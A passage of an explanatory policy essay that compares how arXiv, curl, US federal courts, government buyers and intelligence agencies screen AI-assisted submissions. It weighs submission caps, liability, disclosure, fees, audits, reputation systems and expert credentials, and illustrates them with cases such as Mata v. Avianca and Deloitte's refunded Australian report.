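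The penalty applies only to traces of careless AI use, so authors who delete invented references but leave in a badly mistaken analysis avoid it. Label leakage would never trigger it. Sigurðsson adds that detection tools soon become outdated because AI models improve and authors adapt to arXiv's measures.

Since 1 October, arXiv has limited each submitter to two papers a month, including rejected ones, and three under consideration at once. Avasthi (2026), a biologist who disclosed that Claude had organised her draft, objects that the pace of science now depends on how many papers volunteers can moderate. She argues that a person working with AI agents can get from one question to the next in days. The cap does treat a careful author's third paper like a careless author's, though Boboris calls it a stopgap while arXiv improves its tools. Submissions rose again in October, to a record 42,152,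 according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). One month is too short to judge the cap, but it only affects people who would post more than two papers a month, so it can't prevent a surge of papers from people who post one each.

### Courts

Under Rule 11 of the civil procedure rules, anyone who files a document in a US federal court certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry into its claims. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for citing decisions that ChatGPT had invented and standing by them when questioned. The other side's lawyers did the checking that the signers had skipped, and discovered the problem when they couldn't find the cases.

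Rule 11 also covers people who represent themselves. By late 2025 the legal researcher Damien Charlotin had listed several hundred court cases worldwide involving material invented by AI, and people without lawyers accounted for a large share. They have no law licence to lose, and a fine may be hard to collect. But a ban on AI would hurt these people most, because many can't afford a lawyer. Invented citations are also among the easiest errors to catch, since a clerk or a program can look each one up.

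AI output offered as evidence is harder to check, partly because the other side cannot cross-examine a program. Under Rule 702, expert testimony must help the judge or jury, rest on sufficient facts, and apply reliable methods reliably. The rule covers AI output that an expert witness relied on, but may not cover output that a party submits directly. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) gives the example of facial recognition results presented by someone who merely "pressed the button" and has no idea how the system works.

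The committee therefore drafted a Rule 707, which would apply the Rule 702 standards to AI output offered without an expert. The committee received more than 70 written comments on the draft, according to the agenda book of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026). Some commenters thought it was too early for a rule. The American Civil Liberties Union and others replied that courts already face the problem, especially in criminal cases. Commenters also disagreed about whether a party should always need an expert or could show that a system is reliable in another way, such as with unbiased validation tests.

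The committee's redraft normally requires an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the result, but lets a judge accept other proof "in exceptional circumstances". It also requires advance notice to the other side, so that it has time to check the evidence or hire someone who can. This is a sensible way to combine credentials with track records, but the committee has not said what would count as exceptional.

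Rule 707 is not in force. The committee's parent body sent it back for further study in June 2026, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. In May, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) had put it more than three years away at the earliest. The committee planned to consult technical experts on 15 October, according to LexVisio's *Federal rules committee still reviewing AI expert witnesses* (2026). Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

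### Government buyers and intelligence agencies

Deloitte's partial refund to the Australian government in October 2025 shows what can happen when a buyer relies on credentials. The firm had reviewed a system for penalising welfare recipients, under a contract worth about A$440,000. Chris Rudge, a legal academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that its report cited works that did not exist and included an invented quotation from a court judgment. He was suspicious of one book because it was attributed to a colleague and he had never heard of it. Deloitte repaid the last instalment of its fee and issued a corrected report disclosing its use of a GPT-4o system. The department that commissioned the report said its recommendations still stood.

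Professionals wrote Deloitte's report, but anyone with a library catalogue could have caught these errors. Rudge noticed them because he knew the field, but he didn't work for the department and nobody had asked him to review the report. A department could make payment conditional on a software check of every reference, but a person would still have to read the cited works to see whether they support the claims.

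US intelligence agencies have had written standards for analysis since 2007, in Intelligence Community Directive 203. Assessors mark reports, including those in the Melbourne experiments, on a scale based on the directive. The 2015 version does not mention AI, but it requires analysts to describe the quality of their sources, data and methods, which should cover a model's output as much as an informant's. A White House framework of October 2024 forbade agencies to circulate analysis based solely on AI output without a warning that readers would recognise. An analyst who rewrote a few paragraphs of an AI draft could argue that the result was no longer based "solely" on AI output.

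Agencies also have to review their own finished reports against the directive's standards, though reviewers mostly judge reasoning rather than accuracy. Few other institutions in this section routinely examine work they have already accepted.

### Comparing the rules

| Rule | Who pays for the checking | Good outsiders it shuts out | Bad work it lets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Require credentials | The author, through training or finding an endorser | People with no degree, post or contacts | Careless work by qualified people |
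| Require disclosure of AI use | The reader | Honest users, if readers mark them down | Anything by people who lie |
| Hold the signer liable | The signer, and whoever has to prove the fault | People who can't risk a penalty | Errors that leave no obvious trace |
| Charge for submission | The author | People with little money | Anything worth more to its author than the fee |
| Cap submissions | The institution, up to a limit | Productive people | Bad work within the cap |
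| Audit a sample | The institution | Almost nobody | Most flawed work outside the sample |
| Score past accuracy | Whoever records the outcomes | Newcomers | Work whose outcome nobody can observe |

Disclosure has the worst record of the rules institutions have tried. At curl, it lasted three or four reports. It might work better where lying is riskier, as in a signed court filing or a journal article, especially if authors had to list their checks, because an editor could then repeat one.

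Nobody at curl has tried charging for reports. A reader commenting on Brockmeier's article suggested a $10 fee per report, with $20 back if the flaw is real. Reporters would then lose money unless at least half of their reports were right, and even before AI only one in six was. A careful outsider with that success rate would lose almost $7 per report, but would break even if a real flaw paid $60. At that payment, someone who was right once in 25 times would still lose $7.60 per report. A fee could therefore discourage less accurate reporters without penalizing careful ones if the maintainers set the amounts well, but $10 is a much larger sum in some countries than in others. The team would also have to decide what to do about the roughly 43% of reports that describe an ordinary bug.

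Liability and audits work best together. Suppose a careful check takes an author ten hours, unchecked work is seriously flawed half the time, and the institution audits one submission in 20 and detects 70% of such flaws. An author who skips the check then has a 1.75% chance of being caught. To deter skipping, the penalty has to be worse for the author than losing about 570 hours, or fourteen weeks of full-time work. A year's suspension from arXiv is probably a bigger loss than that for a working physicist, but a very small one for someone who wanted to post one paper. Fines and bans also do little to deter anonymous bug reporters, or litigants who have no lawyer and no money.

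An audit also gives an institution a direct estimate of how much of the work it has accepted is wrong, which none of the other rules provides. A department that buys 200 reports a year could pay specialists to examine ten of them thoroughly. If three had serious flaws, the department would know that its checks were failing, and it could look for what those reports had in common.

Past accuracy is the best evidence where outcomes are visible, but it accumulates slowly. If curl blocked everyone whose first 20 reports were all wrong, it would block only 2.6% of reporters who are right one time in six, and 44% of those who are right one time in 25. It would have read 20 useless reports from each person it blocked, and that person could start again with a new account. This is why Stenberg wants a reputation system that draws on reporters' behaviour in other projects, along with rules about the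 age of an account. A shared record would identify poor reporters sooner and give reporters more reason to protect a good reputation.

Newcomers would need a way into such a system, and a submission limit that rises with a person's record would provide this better than one cap for everybody. For example, arXiv could let a first-time author post one paper without an endorser and raise the limit for authors whose earlier papers held up. Deciding which papers held up would be difficult, because errors can go unnoticed for years. A complete Lean proof could also replace an endorsement, once somebody had read the formal statement.

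Institutions should at least require submitters to do the checks that software can repeat. A bug reporter can supply a program that triggers the flaw, and a lawyer can link to every decision cited. Submitters can do this with little effort using the same AI tools that wrote the work, and outsiders can do it as well as specialists. Institutions can then reject failing submissions before a person reads them.

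### When to insist on credentials

These checks don't catch a wrong comparison group, a label built from the model's own inputs or an important study that nobody cited. If such an error would also have serious consequences, the case for requiring a domain expert is strong. Suppose that 20% of non-experts' analyses contain a serious hidden flaw, that an expert's review would halve this, and that a review costs $5,000. Reviews would then prevent one flaw in every ten analyses, at $50,000 per flaw. That is worth paying to keep a hospital from adopting a dangerous dose or a jury from convicting the wrong person, but not to save a maintainer an hour of work.

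Credentials also give doctors, engineers and lawyers a reason to be careful even when nobody is likely to audit their work, because they can lose their licences. Their training helps them notice omissions.

The requirement makes most sense for the person who checks the work, whoever wrote it. An outsider could then submit an analysis with a signed statement from a specialist who had reviewed it and was liable for the review. The statement should list what the specialist checked, because the firm's name on the Deloitte report did not mean that anyone had looked up the references. The specialist's fee would still keep out some good outsiders, and in court it could keep out a poor defendant's evidence. A public fund could help pay for reviews, as legal aid does for lawyers.

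Institutions can easily underestimate how often they need this kind of review, because errors that are hard to see produce few complaints. If a court has never found a flaw in AI evidence, the evidence may have been reliable, or nobody may have been able to spot the flaws. Having experts examine a random sample of past cases would show which is true.
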